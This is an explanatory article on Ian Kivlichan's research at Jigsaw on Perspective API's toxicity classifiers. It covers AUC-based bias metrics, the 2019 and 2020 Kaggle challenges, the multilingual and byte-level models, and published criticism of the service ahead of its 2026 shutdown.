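# Ian Kivlichan's work on toxicity classification and Perspective API at Jigsaw

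## Perspective API and Kivlichan's part in it

Perspective API is a free service that estimates how toxic a piece of text is likely to seem to readers. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in 2017, and news publishers and social media companies use it to sort their users' comments. Academic researchers have also used it to measure online abuse and test language models. Ian Kivlichan, who started out in quantum computing, worked at Jigsaw on the research behind the service and published on toxicity and data labelling between 2020 and 2023. On its *Research* page, Jigsaw credits Perspective jointly to itself and Google's Counter Abuse Technology team, and some of the best-known work connected with the service does not carry Kivlichan's name.

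### From comment to score

An API, or application programming interface, lets one program call on another. When a reader posts a comment, the news site's software sends the text to Jigsaw and receives a number between 0 and 1 about a tenth of a second later. A higher number means readers are more likely to find the comment toxic. The site decides what to do with the score, since Perspective does not remove comments itself. The site can hold back every comment that scores above a threshold, say 0.8, or it can rank the comments by score and have its moderators (the people who decide what happens to a comment on a live site) work down from the top as time allows. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, describe ranking by toxicity score as the widely used strategy.

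Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Perspective's models learn to recognise such comments from examples labelled by paid raters. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) reproduces the form that Jigsaw's researchers had been using for several years. Raters choose one of four answers for each comment: very toxic (−2), toxic (−1), unsure (0) or not toxic (1). They also rate, on three-point scales, whether the comment attacks someone's identity, insults anyone or contains profanity. Several raters see each comment, because people disagree. According to Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*, some comments in the data that Jigsaw released for its public competitions went to far more than ten raters, and a few to thousands.

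Lees, Sorensen and Kivlichan (2020), in *Jigsaw @ AMI and HaSpeeDe2*, describe how the team built the models at that time. Jigsaw first trained a large multilingual model, which was too big to run on live traffic. It then trained a much smaller network to reproduce the large model's scores, a technique called distillation, and deployed the smaller one. Perspective hosted several such models because it scored text for severe toxicity, profanity, threats, insults and identity attacks as well as general toxicity. By 2022 Jigsaw had moved to the design described in *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022), which works on individual characters instead of whole words and better handles emoji and comments that mix languages.

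### Measuring a classifier with AUC

A threshold that works well on one site may work badly on another, so researchers usually measure a classifier's quality with the AUC ("area under the curve"), which does not depend on the threshold. The curve plots the share of toxic comments that the classifier catches against the share of harmless comments that it wrongly flags, as the threshold moves from high to low. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one.

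Four comments are enough to work one out. The comments and scores here are invented.

| Comment | Raters' label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Only an idiot would write this. | Toxic | 0.9 |
| People like you should stay out of this. | Toxic | 0.4 |
| This damn bus is late again. | Not toxic | 0.6 |
| Thanks for the link. | Not toxic | 0.1 |

Pairing each of the two toxic comments with each of the two non-toxic ones gives four pairs. The first toxic comment scores higher than both non-toxic ones. The second scores higher than the thank-you note but not the complaint about the bus, which contains a swear word. The classifier orders three of the four pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75. A perfect classifier would reach 1, and one that scored at random would average 0.5. No threshold classifies all four comments correctly, because any threshold low enough to catch the second toxic comment also flags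 the bus complaint.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all four would leave it at 0.75, but a site with its threshold at 0.5 would then flag nothing. The size of a Perspective score is harder to interpret than its rank. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, point out that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection in which half the comments were toxic. The toxic share is much lower in real comment sections. Kivlichan and colleagues put it at roughly 2.5% in Civil Comments, a set of about two million comments from news sites.

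Suppose a score of 0.8 did mean an 80% chance of toxicity, or odds of 4 to 1, in the half-and-half collection. Where only one comment in 40 is toxic, the starting odds are 1 to 39 instead of even, so the same score gives odds of 4 to 39, or a chance of about 9%. A moderator who read 0.8 as "80% likely to be toxic" would greatly overestimate the chance, even though the ranking might be excellent.

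### Scale, closure and criticism

Perspective handled 500 million requests a day in 2021, according to a Jigsaw figure cited by Hartmann and colleagues. The New York Times, Vox Media and the comment platform OpenWeb built it into their systems, and it came to cover 18 languages. It spread partly because Jigsaw never charged for it. Researchers could also send in raw text and get back a single number, and the service had more documentation than most commercial ones.

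Jigsaw will end the service on 31 December 2026 because, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, AI has advanced and "there is now less demand for a standalone tool specific to this area". It stopped taking requests for access or larger quotas after February 2026 and is not offering users direct help with moving to an alternative.

The closure prompted Hartmann and colleagues to review how researchers had relied on Perspective. They searched three academic databases and found 768 records. After removing duplicates and irrelevant papers, they obtained the full text of 397, of which 229 used or studied Perspective. Tracing citations added 12 more, bringing the total to 241. The first author classified every paper by hand, mostly from the passages around each mention of the tool. As a check, a language model was given the same passages. Its classifications matched the author's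 in 97.2% of cases on whether to include a paper but in only 80.3% on the type of use, so the breakdown by type is less certain than the total. Of the 241 papers, 83 tested Perspective or compared other systems against it. Another 140 used it as a measuring tool: 50 to study online discussion, 29 to filter training data for language models, and 61 to grade the output of such models. The other 18 were critiques.

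Hartmann and colleagues argue that the definition of toxicity is too loose to validate for a tool used so widely. Part of their case is that Jigsaw's definition assumes toxic comments drive people away, yet in a 2025 experiment they cite, people spent less time on social media after toxic posts were removed from their feeds. On this evidence, toxicity repels some readers and holds others, so the definition treats an effect that depends on the reader as a property of the text. The experiment does not quite settle the matter, because a person can leave one ugly argument and keep scrolling, and time spent on a feed does not show whether they did.

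Their other complaint about the definition is harder to answer. The public wording requires a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and also likely to make people leave. The instructions to raters required only one of the two. Raters could therefore label a comment toxic just for being rude, so the model learned from labels that did not match the published definition. Jigsaw also gave only one-sentence definitions of insults, threats and the other attributes, without explaining how they related to each other or whether the list was complete.

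The second objection is that Perspective's scores changed over time. Jigsaw retrained its models without version numbers or a public log of changes, and announced updates in a group that it said could not cover all of them. As evidence, Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Luiza Pozzobon and colleagues used Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark of opening lines that researchers give to language models to see whether the continuations turn toxic. About 10,000 of the openings had changed from toxic to non-toxic since the original scoring, and 232 had changed the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. A similar rescoring changed the ranking of 37 language models on a widely used benchmark suite. A difference between a new model's score and an older published one might therefore have come from Jigsaw's update rather than from the models themselves.

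How much this matters depends on the user. A news site wants a model that keeps up with new slurs, and Hartmann and colleagues accept that language changes enough to warrant retraining. A site can also check the scores against its own moderators' decisions, whatever definition Jigsaw publishes. Researchers comparing results across years had no such check, and after the closure they will not be able to rerun the old measurements.

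Hartmann and colleagues qualify their own evidence by noting that the volume of criticism does not show that Perspective was worse than its closed competitors. Jigsaw published its training data, descriptions of its models and its own tests for bias, so outsiders could find and document its failures unusually well. Those competitors have left no comparable record.

### Who is credited with what

Kivlichan is an author of part of that published record. Before Jigsaw, Kivlichan studied how quantum computers could simulate chemistry, for instance by calculating how electrons behave in molecules. Exaly's citation index page *Ian D Kivlichan* (2024) lists eight papers from that field, including a much-cited 2019 review of quantum chemistry. The bibliography page *Ian D. Kivlichan* lists seven papers on toxicity or data labelling from 2020 to 2023. Kivlichan later worked at OpenAI and is an author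 of *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024).

The table sets out the credits for the work that bears most closely on Perspective.

| Work | Year | Credited authors |
|---|---|---|
| *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* | 2019 | Borkan and colleagues, without Kivlichan |
| Kaggle challenge on unintended bias | 2019 | Usual citation does not list Kivlichan |
| Kaggle challenge on multilingual toxicity | 2020 | Kivlichan, Sorensen, Elliott, Vasserman, Görner, Culliton |
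| *Jigsaw @ AMI and HaSpeeDe2* | 2020 | Lees, Sorensen, Kivlichan |
| *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration* | 2021 | Kivlichan, Lin, Liu, Vasserman |
| *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* | 2022 | Kivlichan among the authors |

Kaggle is a Google-owned website that hosts machine learning competitions. Jigsaw used it to invite outsiders to work on its open problems. In the 2019 challenge, entrants tried to build classifiers with less bias against identity groups. In the 2020 challenge, they tried to build classifiers that could work in several languages after training on English. *Jigsaw @ AMI and HaSpeeDe2* describes the team's entry in EVALITA, an Italian evaluation campaign for language technology.

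The order of the names is a poor guide to who did what. Kivlichan may come first in the citation for the 2020 challenge only because its six names are in alphabetical order by first name, from Ian to Phil. A note on the 2021 moderator study marks Kivlichan, Zi Lin and Jeremiah Liu as equal contributors, listed alphabetically. The names can also differ between sources. Google's page for the EVALITA entry names only Lees and Kivlichan, while the paper lists Jeffrey Sorensen as its second author.

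Of the seven papers that the bibliography lists from 2020 to 2023, five concern who labels data, why labelers disagree, and how to document their part in building a dataset. Another is the moderator study, and only the EVALITA entry is mainly about building a classifier. The list does not include the 2022 paper on Perspective's character-based model or the 2019 paper on bias metrics, whose methods Kivlichan and his EVALITA co-authors used a year later to check their own models.

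## The 2019 challenge: measuring bias against identity groups

Jigsaw's first toxicity models gave the sentence "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high score. Vasserman's slides about Jigsaw's work, *Conversation—AI*, give more examples of this failure. A notice that a gay and lesbian film festival was starting that day scored 0.82, and a one-line definition of the word "Muslim" scored 0.46. A news site that held back every comment scoring above 0.8 would have withheld the festival notice.

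Jigsaw's researchers first tried to reduce bias against identity groups by fixing the training data, then developed better ways to measure it, and in 2019 invited outsiders to work on the problem in a Kaggle challenge. Kivlichan is not credited as an author on this work but later helped add labels to the challenge data.

### Adding harmless examples

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the fault to the classifier's training data, which was 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of comments overall. About 9.6% of comments in a test sample from the same source were toxic. At that rate, about five in 1,000 comments would contain "gay", and about three of those would be toxic. A model that treated the word as a sign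 of toxicity would have been right more often than wrong on its training data, which had few harmless uses of the word for it to learn from.

To correct this, Dixon and colleagues supplied those examples from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected words, assuming that published articles are rarely toxic. They checked 1,000 passages by hand and found 99.5% harmless. For each word, they added enough passages to bring the toxic share of the text containing it down to the average for the whole dataset. They did this separately for short and long comments, because toxic comments tend to be short. In total, they added 4,620 passages, less than 4% of the original data.

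To test the result, they filled templates such as "I am a … person, ask me anything" and "I hate all …" with about 50 identity terms, which gave 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. They compared the original model, the repaired model and a control model trained with 4,620 randomly chosen article passages, and trained each version ten times. The average AUC on the template sentences was 0.952 for the original, 0.960 for the repaired model and 0.946 for the control. On ordinary Wikipedia comments, the repaired model did almost as well as the original, with an AUC of 0.959 against 0.960.

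Dixon and colleagues also measured false positives, harmless sentences that a model wrongly flags. For each identity term, they took the gap between its false positive rate and the overall rate, then added up the gaps. The total fell from 74.13 to 52.94 with the repair but rose slightly, to 77.72, with the random passages, so the improvement came from the choice of examples, not the extra text. After the repair, more than two-thirds of the variation between terms remained.

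The effect of a biased score depends on how a site uses it. If a site deletes high-scoring comments, a bias against the word "gay" makes it harder to discuss gay people there. Dixon and colleagues point out that if moderators instead review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, harmless comments containing the word will appear sooner than other harmless comments. For this reason they use "unintended bias" for a difference in the model's performance and "unfairness" for the effect on people.

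### Civil Comments

Template sentences are much simpler than the comments people write under news articles, so Jigsaw needed real comments that mentioned identities. It found them in the archive of Civil Comments, a commenting plug-in that ran on about 50 English-language news sites from 2015 to 2017. The company behind the plug-in left its public comments in an open archive when it shut down. According to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, the archive includes each comment's text, timestamp and article but nothing that identifies the user.

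*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) reports that Jigsaw had raters label all 1.8 million comments in the main part of the dataset for toxicity, and about 450,000 of those for the identities mentioned as well. About 195,000 more comments served as test data for the challenge. According to *Conversations Toxicity Detection*, a course page that reproduces Kaggle's description of the data, up to ten raters usually judged each comment's toxicity. The label was the share of raters who chose "toxic" or "very toxic", and the challenge counted a comment as toxic if that share was at least half.

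Raters chose the identities a comment mentioned from 24 options covering gender, sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity, and disability. People can recognise references that a keyword search would miss, such as "same-sex marriage", but they do not always agree. One comment encouraged the "LGBT community" to stand strong, and 80% of its raters marked it as mentioning gay or lesbian people, 60% bisexual people and 30% transgender people.

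The table shows how the toxic share varied with the identity mentioned, as Borkan and colleagues report it.

| Comments | Number | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| All | about 1.8 million | 8.00% |
| Mentioning women | 53,429 | 13.68% |
| Mentioning men | 44,484 | 15.03% |
| Mentioning transgender people | 2,499 | 21.29% |
| Mentioning heterosexual people | 1,291 | 22.77% |
| Mentioning gay or lesbian people | 10,997 | 28.38% |

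The overall share of 8% is about three times the 2.5% that Kivlichan and colleagues later gave for Civil Comments. The share depends on how many raters must call a comment toxic before it counts, so a stricter cutoff may explain the lower figure. The imbalance in the Wikipedia data also appears in this dataset. Comments mentioning gay or lesbian people were three and a half times as likely to be toxic as the average comment, so a model trained on it could easily learn the same bad shortcut.

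The challenge scored entries on only nine of the 24 identities, those with more than 500 examples in the test data: male, female, gay or lesbian, Christian, Jewish, Muslim, Black, white, and psychiatric or mental illness. The cutoff is understandable, since an AUC based on a handful of toxic comments is mostly noise. But it excluded transgender people, even though "transgender" was one of the words on which Perspective's first model had failed.

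### Three AUCs for each group

Calculating a separate AUC for each identity subgroup, meaning the comments that mention a given identity, can miss bias. Dixon and colleagues had shown this with an invented example. Their model separated toxic from non-toxic comments equally well among comments containing "tall", "average" and "short", with an AUC of 0.93 for each word. But it gave every comment containing "short" a higher score, so harmless comments about short people often scored higher than toxic comments about others. The AUC for all the comments together was only 0.79.

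Their first solution was to mix each subgroup with an equally large sample of the whole dataset and calculate the AUC on the mixture. The result depended on how many toxic comments each subgroup contained, which varies a great deal in real data. Borkan and colleagues replaced it with three AUCs. Each takes its toxic comments from either the subgroup or the background data (all the other comments), and its non-toxic comments from either the same source or the other one. In the AUCs' names, "positive" means toxic and "negative" means non-toxic.

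| Metric | Toxic comments from | Non-toxic comments from | What a low value reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Subgroup | Subgroup | The model cannot tell toxic from harmless within the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Background | Subgroup | Harmless comments about the group score too high |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Subgroup | Background | Toxic comments about the group score too low |

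Suppose two toxic background comments score 0.6 and 0.8, and two harmless comments that mention gay people score 0.3 and 0.7. Matching each toxic comment with each harmless one gives four pairs. The toxic comment scores higher in three of them (the exception is 0.6 against 0.7), so the BPSN AUC is 0.75.

Suppose the data also includes two toxic comments that mention gay people, with scores of 0.85 and 0.95, and two harmless background comments, with scores of 0.1 and 0.2. The Subgroup AUC is 1, because both toxic comments that mention gay people score higher than both harmless ones that do. The BNSP AUC is also 1. Over all eight comments, the model correctly orders 15 of the 16 pairs of toxic and harmless comments, for an AUC of 0.94. Only the BPSN AUC shows the problem clearly, and the overall AUC will show less of it as the amount of background data grows.

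### Two versions of Perspective

Borkan and colleagues used these metrics to compare Perspective's first toxicity model with its sixth, which Jigsaw had trained with the extra harmless examples. On the template sentences, the first model's BPSN AUC for "homosexual" was 0.43, which is worse than chance and means that a harmless sentence with this word usually scored higher than a toxic sentence about some other group. The sixth model reached 0.91. For "gay" the figure rose from 0.57 to 0.84, and for "lesbian" from 0.67 to 0.98. The first model's Subgroup AUC had been at least 0.98 for all three words, so it could already distinguish attacks on gay people from harmless sentences about them, but it scored both too high.

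The results on Civil Comments were less impressive. The sixth model did better for most identities on comments shorter than 100 characters, but its results changed little across comments of all lengths. This fits Jigsaw's repair, since most of the passages it added were short. Scores for comments mentioning Black or Asian people did not improve even among the short ones, and Jigsaw had added no harmless examples for those groups. The added passages seem to have helped mainly with the words and lengths they targeted. Comments about Black, Jewish, and gay or lesbian people showed the strongest bias towards toxicity, and those about men, Christians and Asian people the weakest.

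An AUC only reflects errors in which a harmless comment outscores a toxic one, so Borkan and colleagues also compared harmless comments with each other. They used a measure they call the average equality gap, which is the probability that a random harmless comment from the subgroup outscores a random harmless comment from the background, minus one half. The gap is 0 when there is no bias and 0.5 when every harmless comment from the subgroup outscores every one from the background.

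For template sentences with "gay", the gap fell from 0.48 in the first model to 0.47 in the sixth. A harmless sentence containing "gay" still outscored a harmless sentence about another group 97% of the time, down from 98%. For "bisexual", the gap grew from 0.35 to 0.41. The repair moved many harmless sentences with these words below the toxic ones, which is what the BPSN AUC measures, but left them above nearly all the other harmless ones. Moderators who start with the highest scores would still see them early, and a site with a low threshold would still flag them first.

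Even this gap, like the other metrics, misses the difference when a model's scores for one group are spread more widely but have the same average, and the scores for toxic and harmless comments still do not overlap.

### The challenge score and the winning entries

Kaggle ranks entrants by a single number, so Jigsaw had to combine the overall AUC with 27 others, three for each of the nine identities. The formula was:

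Score = 0.25 × overall AUC + 0.25 × M(Subgroup AUCs) + 0.25 × M(BPSN AUCs) + 0.25 × M(BNSP AUCs)

M is a power mean, an average that can give extra weight to high or low values. To calculate it, one raises each of the nine AUCs to the power of −5, averages the results, and raises that average to the power of −1/5. The negative exponent gives lower AUCs more weight.

If a model scores 0.95, 0.95 and 0.70 on three groups, the ordinary average is 0.87 but the power mean is 0.81. Raising the lowest score to 0.75 would add about 0.038 to the power mean, while raising one of the others to 1 would add only about 0.006. Either change would raise the ordinary average by the same amount. Entrants therefore had a strong incentive to find the group their model scored worst on and improve that score.

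More than 3,000 teams took part. The best score was 0.9473, according to a table in Hanu and Thewlis's documentation for *Detoxify*, an open-source toxicity classifier. *Nova-Wang at SemEval-2020 Task 12* (Wang and Marinho, 2020) describes the winning entry as a blend of five models: two versions of BERT, two of XLNet and one of GPT-2. All three types are language models already trained on large amounts of general text, so entrants only had to adapt them to the comments. Vasserman adds that the winners used "identity-aware data weighting", meaning that a training comment counted for more or less depending on the identities it mentioned. Like the 2017 remedy, this weighting rebalances the training data, but it needs no new text.

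Blending models added little to the score. Packt's *Transformer-based solution*, from a book on Kaggle competitions, reports a score of 0.94295 for a small BERT model alone, less than half a percentage point behind the winner. Detoxify, which also uses a single model, reaches 0.9374.

These differences are small compared with the effect that one badly served group can have on the score. If eight groups have a BPSN AUC of 0.95 and the ninth has 0.70, the power mean drops from 0.95 to 0.89 and the final score drops by about 0.015, which is more than the difference between Detoxify and the winner. A score near 0.947 therefore rules out very poor performance on any of the nine groups, at least as measured against the raters' labels, but the gap between harmless comments could remain because the formula contains only AUCs.

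### Labels, dialect and what the score leaves out

All of these metrics treat the raters' labels as correct. Borkan and colleagues call this a significant assumption that does not hold in every use, but they rely on it because many raters judged each comment and the template sentences have labels that hardly anyone would dispute. Adding raters reduces random mistakes, but it does not help if most of them misread a comment in the same way. A classifier that learns to repeat the misreading will then score better. Raters' identities can also affect their judgments.

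The raters also saw each comment without the one it replied to, so they could not always tell a friendly joke from an insult. TensorFlow lists a later set of 9,969 comments for which raters did see the previous comment. It also lists Kivlichan's contribution to the dataset, made in 2021 with Alyssa Lees, Daniel Borkan, Jorge Nario and Tesh Goyal. For about 50,000 comments, they asked raters whether any offence was explicit or implicit and whether it took a form such as sarcasm, humour or a microaggression. TensorFlow warned in June 2022 that this part of the data might have a quality problem.

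A larger gap is that the subgroups depend on whom a comment mentions, not on who wrote it. Jigsaw had little choice, because the archive contains no information about the writers. But this means that a harmless comment in African-American English that mentions no identity belongs to the background data. A classifier could consistently give such comments high toxicity scores and still do well on every subgroup metric, as long as they were a small part of the background.

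Later studies suggest that this is a real problem. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed research on Perspective and reported that it disproportionately flagged African-American English, posts by or about LGBTQIA+ people, and reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility. Researchers found the same pattern for African-American English in academic classifiers, so it was not unique to Jigsaw. Perspective also missed some hatred against marginalised groups, especially implicit hatred.

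Reclaimed slurs are a hard case even where the metrics apply. A slur usually refers to an identity, so a comment containing one would probably fall into a subgroup. But if raters who know nothing about the writer label the comment toxic, a high toxicity score counts as correct.

It is still unclear whether the dialect bias comes from the choice of comments, the instructions to raters or the raters themselves. Hartmann and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot tell, because Jigsaw did not publish enough about its raters. They also conclude that using Perspective to filter language models' training data removes a disproportionate amount of text from the affected communities. Models trained on the remaining text may then be worse at understanding those communities' speech.

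### Later use of the data and metrics

The organisers of the misogyny-detection task at EVALITA, the Italian campaign that Jigsaw's team entered in 2020, adopted the same three AUCs (AMI EVALITA 2020, *Evaluation Metrics*).

In *MAFIA*, Jain, Sathe and colleagues (2024) used the full challenge score to test a new way of reducing bias. They trained small add-on networks for BERT on text in which they had swapped identity words, for instance "man" for "woman", and then combined the networks. The challenge score rose from 0.88 for plain BERT to 0.89. Of the two cross-group measures, only the average BNSP AUC improved, from 0.92 to 0.95, so the new model was better at catching toxic comments about the groups. The average BPSN AUC stayed at 0.86, so the method made no measurable difference to the false alarms that had prompted Jigsaw's work. Their score for plain BERT is well below the 0.943 from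 the competition, so it is not safe to compare results from different set-ups.

The data is still in use as Perspective closes. Hartmann and colleagues call Detoxify the most used open alternative, and its developers updated the software in October 2026. Its "unbiased" model was trained on Civil Comments, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity and the judgments of Jigsaw's raters. Hanu and Thewlis warn users that it is likely to classify comments containing profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author", even when people are joking about themselves.

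## The 2020 challenge: detecting toxicity across languages

Jigsaw had released about two million comments for its earlier Kaggle challenges, all in English. Building a similar dataset for every other language is difficult, partly because far fewer people write online in some languages. In the 2020 challenge, Kivlichan and his co-authors therefore asked entrants to train classifiers on English comments and make them work in six other languages.

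### The task

The English training data combined Civil Comments with 223,549 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, which Jigsaw had used in a 2018 challenge on types of toxicity. Entrants also received 8,000 labelled comments in Turkish, Italian and Spanish for tuning their models. The test set had 63,812 comments in Turkish, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, Russian and French, the last three of which had no labelled examples for entrants to use. According to TensorFlow, the non-English comments also came from Wikipedia talk pages, and each was labelled toxic if most of its raters said it was.

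Kaggle ranked the entries by a single AUC for toxicity, calculated over all six languages together. Unlike the 2019 score, this score had no term for bias against identity groups.

### Carrying English labels into other languages

Many entrants started from XLM-RoBERTa, a language model described in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019). Its developers trained it on text in 100 languages by hiding words and having the model predict them. Because one network handles all the languages, it tends to represent sentences with similar meanings in similar ways, whichever language they are in. Entrants then trained the model further on English comments labelled for toxicity. The model represented a Spanish insult much as it represented English ones, so it gave the Spanish insult a high score without having been trained on any labelled Spanish comments.

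This works less well for an insult with no close English counterpart. Even so, Saifee reports in *Kaggle 3rd Place Solution* that XLM-RoBERTa did decently in the other languages after training on English labels alone. The languages also share the network's limited capacity, so adding more of them helps those with little text up to a point, after which performance falls. Saifee's team therefore added models that other developers had each trained on a single language, and each did better in its language than the multilingual model.

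Entrants could also machine-translate the English comments and keep their labels. However, translation software tends to soften abuse, so a mild Russian sentence could end up labeled "toxic". Arseny Nerinovskiy, whose team came 73rd, told ITMO University that only one of the models his team trained on translations had succeeded.

Pseudo-labelling, which means using a model's own predictions as training labels, gave entrants a way to learn from text that people had actually written in the target languages. *Jigsaw Toxic Comment Kaggle*, a set of notes on the entry by a team called Lingua Franca, explains the procedure:

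1. The team trained XLM-RoBERTa on the English comments.
2. It translated 159,473 of those comments into all six languages. Each translation received the model's score for the English original, a number between 0 and 1, as its label.
3. The model also scored the unlabelled test comments, and the team used those scores as provisional labels.
4. The team trained further models on both sets, most of them built for one language. After each round it averaged the new predictions with the old labels. A French comment with a label of 0.4 and a new prediction of 0.8 would go into the next round with 0.6.

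The labels are guesses, so some may be wrong. Averaging over different models removes some mistakes, but a mistake that all the models make remains after every round.

Lingua Franca's last step could help only on this test. The team compared its earlier submissions and found comments whose scores had risen as its leaderboard result improved. It raised those scores further, for instance from 0.8 to 0.84, and lowered the ones that had been falling. The team was in effect using the leaderboard to learn about the hidden labels, information that a news site scoring a new comment would not have.

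### One score for six languages

More than 1,500 teams took part, and the best score was 0.9536. Saifee's team reached 0.9523 with a blend of about 30 models. *A New Generation of Perspective API* reports that the winning entry had more than five billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), far too many for a service that must respond in a fraction of a second.

Hanu and Thewlis give results by language for Detoxify's multilingual version, a single model with an overall AUC of 0.921.

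| Language | Test comments | In the tuning set? | Detoxify's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 14,000 | Yes | 0.972 |
| Spanish | 8,438 | Yes | 0.927 |
| Portuguese | 11,012 | No | 0.910 |
| Russian | 10,948 | No | 0.898 |
| French | 10,920 | No | 0.896 |
| Italian | 8,494 | Yes | 0.892 |

The model scored eight percentage points higher on Turkish than on Italian, a gap that the overall figure does not show. The comments and raters differed between languages, which may account for some of the gap, so the table does not prove that the model is best at detecting toxicity in Turkish.

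The overall AUC is also an odd summary of results across six languages. If the toxic share were the same in each, only about 17% of the pairs used to calculate it would consist of two comments in the same language. The rest would pair, say, a toxic French comment with a harmless Turkish one, a comparison that a French news site never has to make. An entrant could raise the overall AUC by moving all the scores for one language up or down, even though this wouldn't change the order of comments within that language.

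The score is also a poor measure of how a model treats comments about particular identities. A model that rated every harmless French comment about gay people as toxic would probably have scored only slightly lower, because few comments mention gay people.

### Jigsaw's own attempt at Italian

Lees and colleagues, including Kivlichan, faced the same problem when they entered two tasks at EVALITA 2020. HaSpeeDe2 involved detecting hate speech and stereotypes in Italian tweets and news text. AMI covered misogyny and aggressiveness in tweets, and included a separate test for bias using sentences made from templates.

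They first tried the large multilingual model behind Perspective on the tasks' training data. Its toxicity score separated hate speech from other text fairly well, with an AUC of 0.82. For misogyny the AUC was 0.398, which is worse than chance, so a misogynous tweet usually scored lower than a non-misogynous one. The model's profanity score had an even lower AUC for misogyny, 0.288, which suggests that the other tweets contained more swearing.

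For most of its submissions, the team used a version of BERT that it had trained on a billion user comments by the same hidden-word method, then on labelled comments in several languages, and finally on the Italian data. The first HaSpeeDe2 submission used an ordinary multilingual BERT instead. The team used none of Perspective's models.

The organisers scored entries by F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of target items that the model finds. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and these figures are averages over the classes.

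| Test | First submission | Second submission |
|---|---|---|
| HaSpeeDe2 tweets, hate speech | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| HaSpeeDe2 tweets, stereotypes | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| HaSpeeDe2 news, hate speech | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| HaSpeeDe2 news, stereotypes | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| AMI, misogyny and aggressiveness | 0.738 | 0.741 |
| AMI, bias test | 0.649 | 0.883 |

Training on comments seems to have helped with tweets, but detection of hate speech in news text got worse. The two AMI submissions took the top two places in the main task, and the second submission also came first among participants in the bias test. For that submission, the team added about 11,000 sentences from Italian Wikipedia containing words such as "donna" (woman) and "casalinga" (housewife), all labelled harmless. Dixon and colleagues had used the same remedy in English. But the team also added the organisers' template sentences, which resembled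 the test, so the rise in score from 0.649 to 0.883 cannot be credited to the Wikipedia text alone.

The bias check gave mixed results. Nine of the ten models in the AMI ensemble mostly did well on the template sentences, while the tenth performed at about chance for every identity term. On real tweets containing "donna", nearly all the models did substantially worse than on other tweets. Lees and colleagues concluded that judging bias from template sentences alone was "probably unwise".

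In its error analysis, the team attributed many of the hard cases to missing context, humour and quotation. One tweet quoted someone as saying that certain Roma are Italian citizens but "not equal to us". The organisers labelled it hate speech, but the model scored it 0.00003, perhaps because it contains no abusive word. Another tweet, labelled as not hateful, scored 0.99996. It contained "sfigati" (losers), which was missing from the model's vocabulary, so the model split it into "sfiga" and "ti". Two of the three training examples containing "sfiga" were hate speech, but the team found no general link between split words and errors.

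### A model without a vocabulary

Perspective's next model dropped the fixed vocabulary. *A New Generation of Perspective API*, which describes the model, has seven authors, including Lees and Sorensen but not Kivlichan. The design, called Charformer, reads text as bytes, the units in which computers store characters. At each position it scores blocks of one to four bytes by how useful each is as a unit. It then blends the blocks according to those scores and shortens the sequence by half before the main network processes it. Because the model learns how to group letters, a misspelling does not have to match any entry in a list.

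Jigsaw tested the model on comments sent to Perspective, which it had translated into several languages and asked raters to label. The model's AUC averaged 0.919 across 12 languages, against 0.840 for a comment-trained BERT much like the EVALITA one. The AUC rose from 0.649 to 0.896 in Japanese but fell from 0.982 to 0.977 in English. Reading bytes probably explains only part of the overall improvement, because mT5, a multilingual model of about the same size with a fixed vocabulary, averaged 0.906. The advantage of reading bytes was clearer when the researchers disguised words, for example by writing "4" for "a". In that test, a smaller Charformer beat every model they compared it with at every level of disguise.

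The larger Charformer scored 0.937 on the 2020 challenge's test set, close to the winner's 0.954, though it had only about a twentieth as many parameters as the winner. The older Perspective models scored 0.877, even without Turkish, which Perspective did not support.

The new model still shared a flaw with Perspective's first English model. In Japanese and Korean, its BPSN AUC for the word "homosexual" was 0.5 or lower, so it scored harmless sentences containing the word far too high.

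In December 2021 Jigsaw began using Charformer for ten new languages or variants, including Arabic, Japanese, Hindi and Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English written in Latin letters. English, German and five other languages stayed on the older models for the time being.

### Unequal scores in use

Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, found that Perspective scored an English sentence containing a strong Hindi insult at 0.10, but scored the same sentence at 0.97 with the equivalent English insult. Indian users commonly use the Hindi insult when writing in English, so this was a gap in the service they had at the time. The test came before the Hindi and Hinglish launch, so it does not show how Charformer handles the word. Perspective also gave high scores to some harmless words. It scored "You are a Tamilian!" at 0.74,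 compared with 0.17 for "You are a Californian!"

Perspective API scored German text too high. For *Toxic Bias* (2023), Nogara, Pierri and colleagues collected about 2.7 million tweets from 11 European countries. The median toxicity score was 0.075 in the German-speaking countries and 0.023 in the others. To check whether the German tweets were simply ruder, they translated German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions. The median was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. A site that removed every tweet scoring above 0.7 would have removed about ten times as many in German as in translation.

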